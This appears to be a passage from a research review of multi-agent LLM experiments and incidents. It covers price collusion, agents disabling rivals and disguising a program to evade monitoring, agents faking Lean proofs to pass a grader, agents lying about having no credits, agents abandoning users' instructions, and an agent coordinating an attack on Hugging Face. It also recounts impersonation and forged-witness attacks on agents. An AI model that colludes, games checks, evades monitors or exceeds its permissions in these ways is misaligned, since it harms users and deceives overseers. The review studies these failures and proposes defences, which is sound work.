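The threshold is 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. When prices are public, sellers can see every undercut, so they can enforce a high price without communicating.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, though. Sellers with the same costs would also end up with equal prices if they competed as hard as possible, because each would keep undercutting the others until the price was close to cost. The better measure is how far prices stayed above cost, but Anthropic gives no prices or profits for either version. Its account shows that the agents with a private channel made an agreement, but not how much they gained from it or whether the silent agents gained less.

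Auctions also give agents opportunities to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz cite *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence of collusion between LLM agents. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Each agent received a prompt with instructions to maximise its total profit and directions for sending optional messages, but no suggested use for the messages.

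Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and to take turns at the best trades. A Grok 4 agent, for example, suggested that one seller should get the highest bid in the next round and another in the round after that. Such a scheme requires sellers to keep the same names between rounds, so that they can remember whose turn it is. Sellers sent some of their price-fixing proposals to individual agents and broadcast others.

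OpenAI's o3 read the records and rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The models tested included o3 itself, which rated 51% of its own games 7 or higher. The ratings don't measure how much prices rose, and the post doesn't compare these games with games without messages.

In some games, the software blocked messages between agents in the same role, which should have prevented sellers from forming a cartel. Some sellers made deals with buyers instead. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The low asking price and high bid put both of them ahead of their rivals. These deals may have been less serious than o3's ratings of 9 and 10 suggest, since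 buyers and sellers agree on prices in any ordinary market. They were unfair mainly because the auction was supposed to give every seller the same chance.

### Eliminating rivals without an alliance

Agents may also try to eliminate their rivals without a secret channel or an accomplice. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's software. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring software, which didn't authenticate that identity, would leave it alone.

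Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents explained their conflicting instructions and apologised in notes attached to their code or in text files, then asked for a human to step in. Agents could use the shared machine both to attack each other and to make peace, and in some runs with the Mythos models, an agent first locked out its rivals and later restored their access.

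### When secrecy matters

Keeping a plan private matters mainly when outsiders could use what they learn to counter it. In Liar's Bar, allies told each other which cards they held. The plan depended on secrecy, because the next outsider in turn would have known exactly when to challenge them if they had posted this on a public board. Price-fixing depends less on secrecy. If every seller has joined, buyers have nowhere else to go, so reading the agreement helps them only if they can complain to someone with the power to break it up. Agents in snats's token experiment didn't need secrecy either. They could discuss whom to rob in an open log because no agent could lock its balance.

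By this reasoning, closing private channels should help most where potential victims can defend themselves once they know about a plan. It should help much less where they can't, or where colluding agents can coordinate by watching prices or hiding messages in ordinary text. The operator can also read a private channel without opening it to the other agents, which preserves its legitimate uses.

A fairer test would compare three versions of the same group. In the first, all agents would share a single public channel. In the second, two of them would also have their own channel, which everyone could read. In the third, only those two could read it. Any change between the first and second versions would come from extra communication, and any change between the second and third from secrecy. The researchers could then tell the outsiders that the private channel exists, without showing them its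 contents, to see whether suspicion alone makes them more careful or less cooperative.

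## Long-running simulations with many agents

Most of the groups described so far were small and ran for no more than a few dozen rounds. When more agents share an environment, or share it for days, one agent's discovery can spread to the rest, and an agent can take revenge for an old wrong. In the largest of these simulations, agents had lasting names and several open channels, which they used to cheat, expose cheats and retaliate.

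### A hundred mathematicians and one loophole

In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers led by Davide Paglieri published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The study used 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompt, which presented them as peers at a scientific conference. According to the technology site tbreak, they differed only in their assigned mathematical speciality. The agents had to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

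According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the agents could post on a public board and send each other private messages. Whenever the grading software accepted a proof, it copied the file into a library that every agent could read. The prompt included a warning that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains the loophole. The grader checked that a submission contained none of four forbidden commands, left the original statement unchanged and ran without errors. It didn't check what the symbols in the statement meant. An agent called prover-theta noticed that it could redefine them, much as a student could prove that 2 + 2 = 5 by first defining "5" as four.

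The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Agents claimed the other 34 with fake proofs in the next 27 minutes. Prover-theta didn't have to tell anyone about the trick, because the library automatically published Prover-theta's fake proofs. Agents that consulted the library to learn good technique worked out the method and saved it in their notes. Later they also shared it in messages.

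| Group | Share of agents | Response to the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

Only the first three groups, 38% of the agents, knew how to cheat and could choose whether to do it. Nearly two-thirds of these agents refused and the rest cheated, so the overall rate of 14% understates how often agents cheated once they knew how.

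Notes written by the agents that switched to cheating suggest why they did so. One had feared losing credit, but after seeing fake proofs pass, it decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete "with math alone" until cheats had repeatedly beaten it to a solution. Each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof the grader accepted, so the unsolved problems were in effect a common pool that honest agents could see shrinking.

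### Naming cheats without the power to stop them

The whistleblowers investigated without being asked. Prover-beta examined the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw on its own machine but didn't submit a fake proof. It posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Demands to disqualify cheats or remove their credit make sense only if the agents could tell who had submitted the fake proofs.

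Knowing who had cheated didn't help the agents, because they couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author, and nobody was reading the complaints they sent to the organisers. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

A bad reputation also didn't hurt the cheats because, unlike the defectors in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, they didn't need anyone's help. Prover-beta's boycott therefore only removed a competitor. The problems also ran out in less than half an hour, so the cheats had few future gains to lose.

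Paglieri and colleagues argue that the channels that spread the exploit also made resistance possible. The Next Web adds that cutting off communication wouldn't have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. The published accounts don't describe a run without the channels, so neither claim is an experimental finding.

These arguments are partly convincing. Prover-theta found the loophole alone and might have claimed many of the remaining problems alone. Without the library, other agents couldn't have examined its proofs, but they would also have had nothing to copy, and only one agent in 100 had discovered the trick in the first 57 minutes. Closing the library would probably have meant fewer cheating agents, though not necessarily fewer fake proofs. The board and the messages are easier to defend, since the trick had begun to spread without them and the whistleblowers needed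 them to send warnings, although the warnings didn't stop the spread.

The mix of cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, according to tbreak, so it wasn't peculiar to one group. Some of the good behaviour may still have depended on the setting. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' alignment, and an agent that thinks it is being tested this way may be more likely to report others.

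### Towns where victims know the thief

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each of the first four towns used a different model for all its agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The residents had the same names and roles in every town. Each agent's prompt listed the other agents' names, locations and approximate credits, and summarised the agent's past relationship with each of them. Agents could talk in person, send private messages, write blogs, post on a public billboard and punish each other.

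An agent in these towns died if its energy fell to zero. It needed credits to recharge and started with three. It could earn more by persuading its peers to vote for its achievements, or steal up to ten from a nearby agent. According to the theft tool's description, the victim and any bystanders would know who had done it. The victim always learned the thief's name, whereas in snats's token experiment a thief had to know the victim's name in order to steal.

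The prompt encouraged some of the conflict. It described violence and theft as illegal, but it also listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, which was one of the needs agents had to maintain. It instructed Anchor, the "conflict mediator", to create real stakes through physical confrontations, among other means. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to "take what you can", and Flora, the resource strategist, to use its resources to win loyalty or destabilise rivals. But the agents themselves decided when to commit a crime and against whom.

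The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post about the same study. They count successful assaults, thefts and arson attacks. The last column counts messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits when the town's ledger showed it had some.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | False claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
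| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 7 |

These numbers are approximate. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town instead of 352, and they attribute 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The differences between the single-model towns are much larger than these discrepancies. A low crime rate didn't always mean a town was doing well. The GPT-5-mini town had little crime, but its agents all died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

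Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, divides the Grok town's crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arson attacks. They all happened in about four days, before the last agent died. The prospect of being identified clearly didn't deter the thieves, and their victims knew whom to attack because the thieves were identifiable.

According to the log, this began on the first day when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor called Flora a thief and threatened to put a bounty on it unless it paid back double. Such chains of retaliation continued until the population died out. Agents showed little sign of revenge in the punishment games described earlier, but there a punished agent could only take away some of a peer's tokens and could not threaten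 or rob it.

The names don't explain the violence, because the Claude agents had the same names and committed no crimes. On the first day they passed a dozen measures, including a system of trust scores for agents. They also made the largest number of false claims of poverty, typically telling several peers that they would shut down unless somebody sent a credit. Such a claim is also exploitation if it persuades another agent to send one, but a count of thefts doesn't include it.

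The figure of 18 deceptive messages makes deception look more widespread than it was, because the same plea sent to five peers counted five times. A language model originally flagged 29 messages in the Claude town as deceptive, and 18 remain after excluding 11 from experiments in deception that the agents had openly declared. All 29 came from about six episodes.

### Theft as retaliation

In the mixed town, five of the ten agents committed 24 thefts. Mira stole 11 times and Flora nine. Both ran on Gemini, and together they committed 91% of the town's crimes. Blackbox, which ran on Grok and had instructions to take what it could, stole only once, so the agents' roles don't explain who stole.

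Kade, a Claude agent, committed two of the thefts. Akkil and colleagues treat them as evidence of "normative drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of those around it. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

Revenge is a simpler explanation that fits the details. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. If Kade had adopted the town's norms, it would probably have robbed other residents as well. Instead, it seems to have used Flora's name to target the agent that had harmed it. Kade had no reason to take revenge in the Claude town, where nobody burned anything.

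The evidence that peaceful neighbours restrain violent models is no stronger. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, but the first figure covers ten roles and the second only three. Each assault in the all-Grok town was also likely to provoke another, which would raise the crime rate there even if the agents were equally ready to start a fight in both towns. Akkil and colleagues take the levelling off of crime in the mixed town after 8 April as a possible sign of growing restraint, but the company reports that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

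Residents of the same town were also the most generous, giving each other an average of 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude town. Public writing also let them build on each other's work. On day 12, Lovely, the other Claude agent, published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour that cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade. Akkil and colleagues call this a two-agent research programme, but one citation of Kade's work is weak evidence for that.

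### Voting to delete a peer

The residents could also delete an agent if 70% voted for it. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the town's governance and Mira's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

In September 2026 the company released a second study, which ran seven towns for 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. According to Barkley, agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. Barkley doesn't report what the peer was accused of, how many agents voted to remove it, or whether the false information started with an agent or with the researchers. The episode shows that agents will vote to delete a peer based on an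 unverified claim, but not how often they would do so without the researchers' interference.

Unlike the whistleblowers at DeepMind's imaginary conference, who made true accusations but had no power to act on them, these agents could act on accusations but apparently didn't routinely check them. A lasting name makes both kinds of mistake possible because it lets a group agree on whom to punish, whether or not the accusation is true.

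A 70% voting threshold offers less protection if the voters are copies of one model, since they may all make the same mistake. In the first study's Claude town, 98% of votes on proposals were in favour.

Residents could also be wrong about whether a peer existed. In the mixed town, they voted to create an agent called Lux, and the town hall recorded the proposal as carried out. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter, but Akkil and colleagues found no such agent in the town's database.

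### Attacks when energy runs out

Scarcity might explain some of the crime in these towns, but credits were scarce in all of them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* isolates scarcity by placing two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and supplying no more. Staying still cost one unit per step and moving cost two. An agent could share energy, or kill the other agent and take what it had left, which would at most double the killer's remaining time. The prompt described these options without telling the agents to survive.

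| Model | Trials with an attack | Same, when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sharing figures are for the version that didn't mention a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't attack any other agents in the study's larger simulation, where up to 60 agents could gather energy, reproduce, share and fight. This suggests that extreme scarcity can bring out aggression in a model that otherwise seems peaceful, though the two settings also differed in other ways.

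The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition. Even with so few trials, the difference between GPT-4o, which attacked in five, and a model that never attacked is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The effect of the word "game" is less certain. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from five trials to one, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

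The study interprets this drop as a sign that GPT-4o had a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when it thought the danger was only a game. But the result is equally consistent with GPT-4o responding to cues about what kind of story it was in. None of these models is recent, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

The agents could also talk, but this didn't prevent attacks. One agent reasoned that it should consider killing Agent1 for its energy because Agent1 had not answered its last message. It then wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." A channel can apparently make attacks more likely if an agent treats silence as a reason to give up on a peer. Sending a message used energy in this simulation, so a peer close to death had a good reason not to reply.

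The study had only two agents, so identity made no difference to whom they attacked. It can't show whether agents in a larger group would attack the weakest peer, the richest, or the one that had attacked them before.

### Mistaken for saboteurs

Agents that know nothing about their peers can also treat them as enemies. This happened in the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which three agents had conflicting instructions for rewriting one program. Each agent had four hours and its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three controlled.

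The agents learned about each other from traces left on the shared machine. An agent would install its version of the program and later find another in its place. Either a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions could have replaced it, which may be why the agents were so quick to assume sabotage. Agents could see account names on the machine, such as u2 and u3, but could not tell from them what the others had been asked to do. An agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered locking both accounts out and recognised that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

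Disguises made the mistake harder to correct. The Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass its program off as a rival's, and an Opus 4.8 agent gave a hidden program a name that made it look like part of the machine's routine maintenance. An agent that discovered such a disguise would have had better evidence of bad faith than before.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds: settlement by force, in which one agent locked the others out; settlement by passivity, in which all but one gave up; and truce, in which all three agreed on how to stop. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours, while dozens of conflicts in runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unsettled after four hours.

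The truces depended on the agents' written notes, which let the others see that their instructions conflicted. Some agents confessed, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to its disguised program.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest, rather than leave the decision to a human. The agent responsible for the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The Rust version won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the agents had decided among themselves which user's instructions to abandon, partly on the basis of a test that one of them had tried to bias.

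All the models could leave notes on the shared machine, but Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents usually didn't. Being able to leave notes was therefore not enough, because the agents also had to suspect that their opponents might have reasons of their own. Anthropic believes the two older models repeatedly failed to consider this. Telling all three models at the start that a colleague had different instructions would show how much of the fighting came from this misunderstanding.

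### The limits of a few large runs

Anthropic's experiment ran each model 120 times, enough to show that some models make peace more often than others. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report only one run in detail, but they say the general pattern was the same each time. The contrast between no crimes and 683 therefore probably reflects how the models responded to that script. Neither project changed what agents could see of each other or how they could talk, and the published accounts of DeepMind's swarm describe no such change. Repeated runs under the same conditions therefore can't show how those conditions affected the results.

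All the cheating in the swarm's final 27 minutes followed from one discovery by prover-theta, so the 100 agents were not independent of each other. If the remaining problems had lasted two hours, more of the unaware agents would probably have noticed the fake proofs, and the shares of converts and whistleblowers could have been quite different.

A single run can still disprove a general claim. The 71 thefts in the Grok town show that agents will sometimes steal even when their victims know who they are. Agents in the Claude town had visible names and a tool for theft but didn't rob each other during the 15-day run, so these conditions don't always lead to theft within that time.

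DeepMind's swarm would be the easiest of the three to turn into a controlled experiment, because the run took only 85 minutes. A scripted agent could submit the first fake proof at a fixed time, so that the result wouldn't depend on when an agent found the loophole. The researchers could then vary whether agents can see who wrote each library entry and whether they have a procedure for suspending a cheat. If names help only agents that can act on them, hiding the names should make little difference in the runs without that procedure.

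## Incidents and live platforms

In the simulated towns, researchers chose the residents' names, wrote their roles and gave them a tool for stealing. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, nobody intended the agents to meet, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages, named themselves and used real software on the real internet. They were not prompted to play rivals in a survival game, although OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and switched off some of its usual restrictions.

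Nobody reran the week with the names hidden, and the outside investigators couldn't query the research model that most of the agents ran on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and it made errors that they didn't notice for some time.

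Tests on live platforms fall between incidents and experiments. The agents have real accounts and long histories, but researchers stage the attacks. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Names on an unplanned message board

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but all of them could reach the same store of software packages. Many of the agents that ended up using the store as a message board had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents there, and on 8 July one agent worked out that it could leave text for others to read and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. These agents wrote for other agents to read, whereas those in Abrahamsson and colleagues' shared-storage experiment seldom showed any sign of knowing that they had peers.

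The board had no accounts, so the agents made up their own names, often from the name or number of their task. The first agent to post called itself PHASEONE10841 after the program it had to attack. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined under a similar name, and the first agent passed on its notes. Other agents with identical tasks formed teams. These names were useful, unlike the model-family labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, because readers could see from them who was working on the same problem.

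The names also served as addresses. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and addressed about 25,000 messages to particular recipients. A typical request contained the names of the sender and recipient, a question, and a tag to put on the reply. Some agents set up personal mailboxes, which kept replies from getting lost in a long public list but which anyone could read. The first mailbox never received a message, but another agent had the same idea about five hours later and others copied it. One mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

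The second PHASEONE agent became a manager, sending hundreds of assignments to named agents, who often passed parts of the work on. These made up about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were on the board when the attack took off.

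### Trust or division of labour

Names let a manager give different jobs to different agents and let the workers report back. It is less clear that names made agents trust each other, since agents that can test a claim don't need to trust its author. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after a second agent repeated the first successful intrusion and posted the results.

The agents' reasons for joining support the same conclusion. A model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Nearly all hoped to find information that would help them pass their tasks, 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours. Some agents had more than one reason, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check the classifications in detail. There was also no category for trust in a particular agent, so the counts can't rule it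 out as a reason.

Agents cooperated even with peers that had no track record. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newcomer that had done little more than state its task. Training may explain this better than names do. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. An agent trained this way might accept an assignment regardless of the name attached to it.

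Some exchanges suggest that names affected how agents behaved. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but give the others useful information. When it tried to delay the experiment for two hours, another agent addressed it by name and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A apparently went ahead, reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go". The other agent could press it this way only because KAM1196A still had the name under which it had made the promise. KAM1196A believed that an earlier mistake had already reduced its chances, so it may have had little to lose. Still, agents can use a lasting name to hold another agent to a promise, even one that harms it.

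In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to request access to data. Agent 38148c, whose discoveries had made the attack possible, vetoed this as social engineering. The first agent obeyed and noted who had objected. But it had invited anyone to object, so a veto from an unknown agent might have had the same effect.

To test whether names create trust as well as help organise work, an experimenter could replace the name on each message with a new code. Agents could still answer a message and divide up tasks, but they couldn't recognise its author later. If they then shared work as before but broke more promises, the names must have been creating trust too.

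### Signatures after a mix-up

For about four days, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another by confusing their names, and that this had triggered an unintended response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, posting public keys beside their names so that readers could check that the same agent had signed later messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys. They sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the board's total.

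The scheme proved only that messages were signed with the same key. Nobody confirmed the first claim to a name, so an agent could have posted a key beside another agent's name and impersonated that agent from then on. Signatures also help only readers that check them, and at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The attack peaked two days before the first signature appeared, so hundreds of agents had coordinated against an outsider under names that nobody had verified. Signatures later helped the same agents coordinate more reliably. One agent created its key pair to make high-stakes messages more trustworthy.

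Some weeks earlier, agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-given names. That averages fewer than five posts per name, too few for most names to earn a reputation. A self-given name also doesn't reveal who runs the agent. OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki case, but researchers have since found ten more sites and haven't traced most of them to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

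### A display name taken as proof

Names on the OpenAI agents' board weren't tied to accounts. On most services they are, but this helps only if agents check the account. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested six agents that had email, memory files, control of their own virtual machines and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The software that ran the agents, OpenClaw, isn't meant for several users at once, and the team ignored its security advice, so the failures reflect a careless, though not unrealistic, deployment.

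Discord gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already talked, Ash detected that the ID was still the researcher's and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its previous suspicions, and it accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it wiped its memory files, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

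Changing channels separated the researcher from a bad record, just as returning under a new name would have. Private channels can therefore help impostors as well as conspirators. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so it can check the ID in every channel. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often the trick would work.

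After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash spread an invented accusation. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others, and within minutes participants were asking about the message. Checking the sender would have confirmed that the message came from Ash. Authenticating the last sender in a chain doesn't help if someone has deceived that sender about who is giving the orders.

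Two other agents, Doug and Mira, were more suspicious. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor now controlled Andy's accounts. Neither believed it. They messaged Andy's Discord account and took the reply, that it was still their creator, as conclusive, although an impostor controlling the account would have said the same. They also took each other's agreement as extra confirmation, although both relied on that one account. A secret agreed with Andy beforehand would have been a better test.

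Doug and Mira also showed how a recognisable name can protect agents. Another researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they compared notes, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so the warning's effect may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

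### Reputation on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had built up weeks of history. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, trade in a marketplace, and upvote or downvote each other's posts. An agent with a low score lost access to some tools, so agents could punish each other by downvoting.

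In one test, an attacker manipulated an agent called Bob into posting a false warning that another agent, Charlie, was acting suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of the comments. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. Unlike the whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm, these agents could punish others, and they used that power against a peer that questioned a false accusation.

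Zhu and colleagues' agents mostly recognized slander as false because they had dealt with the slanderers themselves. In the Microsoft test, the attacker never posted, so it couldn't get a bad reputation. It used up Bob's reputation instead. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether Charlie lost any tools as a result.

The attackers also faked witnesses by registering three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account privately asked an agent for information as part of an invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm the story. Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then listed five agents it had talked to privately and summarized each conversation.

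The trick works because agents that count accounts instead of independent sources greatly overrate the evidence. A few agents didn't make this mistake, and one of them replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an audit is real, and that a witness is four times as likely to confirm a real audit as a fake one. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), which raises the chance from 10% to 88%. If one person controls all three accounts, the second and third confirmations add nothing, and the chance should rise only to 31%.

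A directory of agents' names meant that an attacker needed only one name to reach all six agents in a test group. The message asked each recipient to send the attacker private data from its owner's wallet, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents complied, and the message then kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until they reached limits on their actions.

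Open channels may also spread resistance. One agent responded to the attacks by writing a manifesto about privacy, which became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research did not report refusal rates before and after the manifesto or include a comparison group of agents that couldn't read it, so its effect is uncertain.

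### What verification prevents

Proposals for identifying agents differ mainly in who vouches for a name.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the name | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent account ID | The platform | Passing as someone by copying a display name | Stealing or sharing an account |
| Key that an agent publishes itself | Nobody | Posting as an agent whose key readers already know | Claiming a name first, or creating many names |
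| One root credential per verified person | An issuer that checks people | Posing as several independent witnesses | Collusion between different people's agents |
| Log of who sent what to whom | The platform | Hiding where a message started | Harm before anyone reads the log |

An account ID is the simplest identifier, and it would have protected Ash if Ash had checked it in every channel. But it works on only one platform, and several agents may share one account. Anderson notes that in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

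A key works across platforms. The decentralised identifiers that Ramil and colleagues describe are based on keys, as was the scheme that OpenAI's agents devised. But an agent can generate as many keys as it likes, so a key alone wouldn't have exposed the three false auditors. Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a verified person, which would have exposed them because all three accounts would have led back to one owner. The owner would lose some privacy, although a trusted intermediary of the kind Chan and colleagues suggest could confirm that two agents have different owners without naming the owners.

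Microsoft Research recommends similar protection against false accounts, along with checks that sources are independent and logs that trace where information came from. Standards are still at an early stage. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity and authorisation.

Verification can make punishment fairer, because it stops agents from punishing a peer for messages someone else forged in its name. It would not have helped Charlie, because Bob posted the accusation from its own account.

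A verified agent may also be following somebody else's instructions. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but complied every time after some rewording. It removed people from the server and sent another agent emails meant to make it shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked. Verifying Ash's identity would not have helped the other agents, because the messages did come from Ash. A record of who edited the document, and when, would have been more useful.

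Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't determine what that agent is allowed to do. If snats's tool had required a signature on every withdrawal, agent-1 could have signed its request for agent-3's tokens and received them. Requiring the owner's approval would have prevented the theft, but only if the tool could verify that the approval came from agent-3.

Permissions are much less effective against collusion, because each colluding agent may stay within its own permissions. For example, two sellers with verified identities can agree on a high price that each is allowed to charge, and each can use the other's signature to confirm who made the promise.
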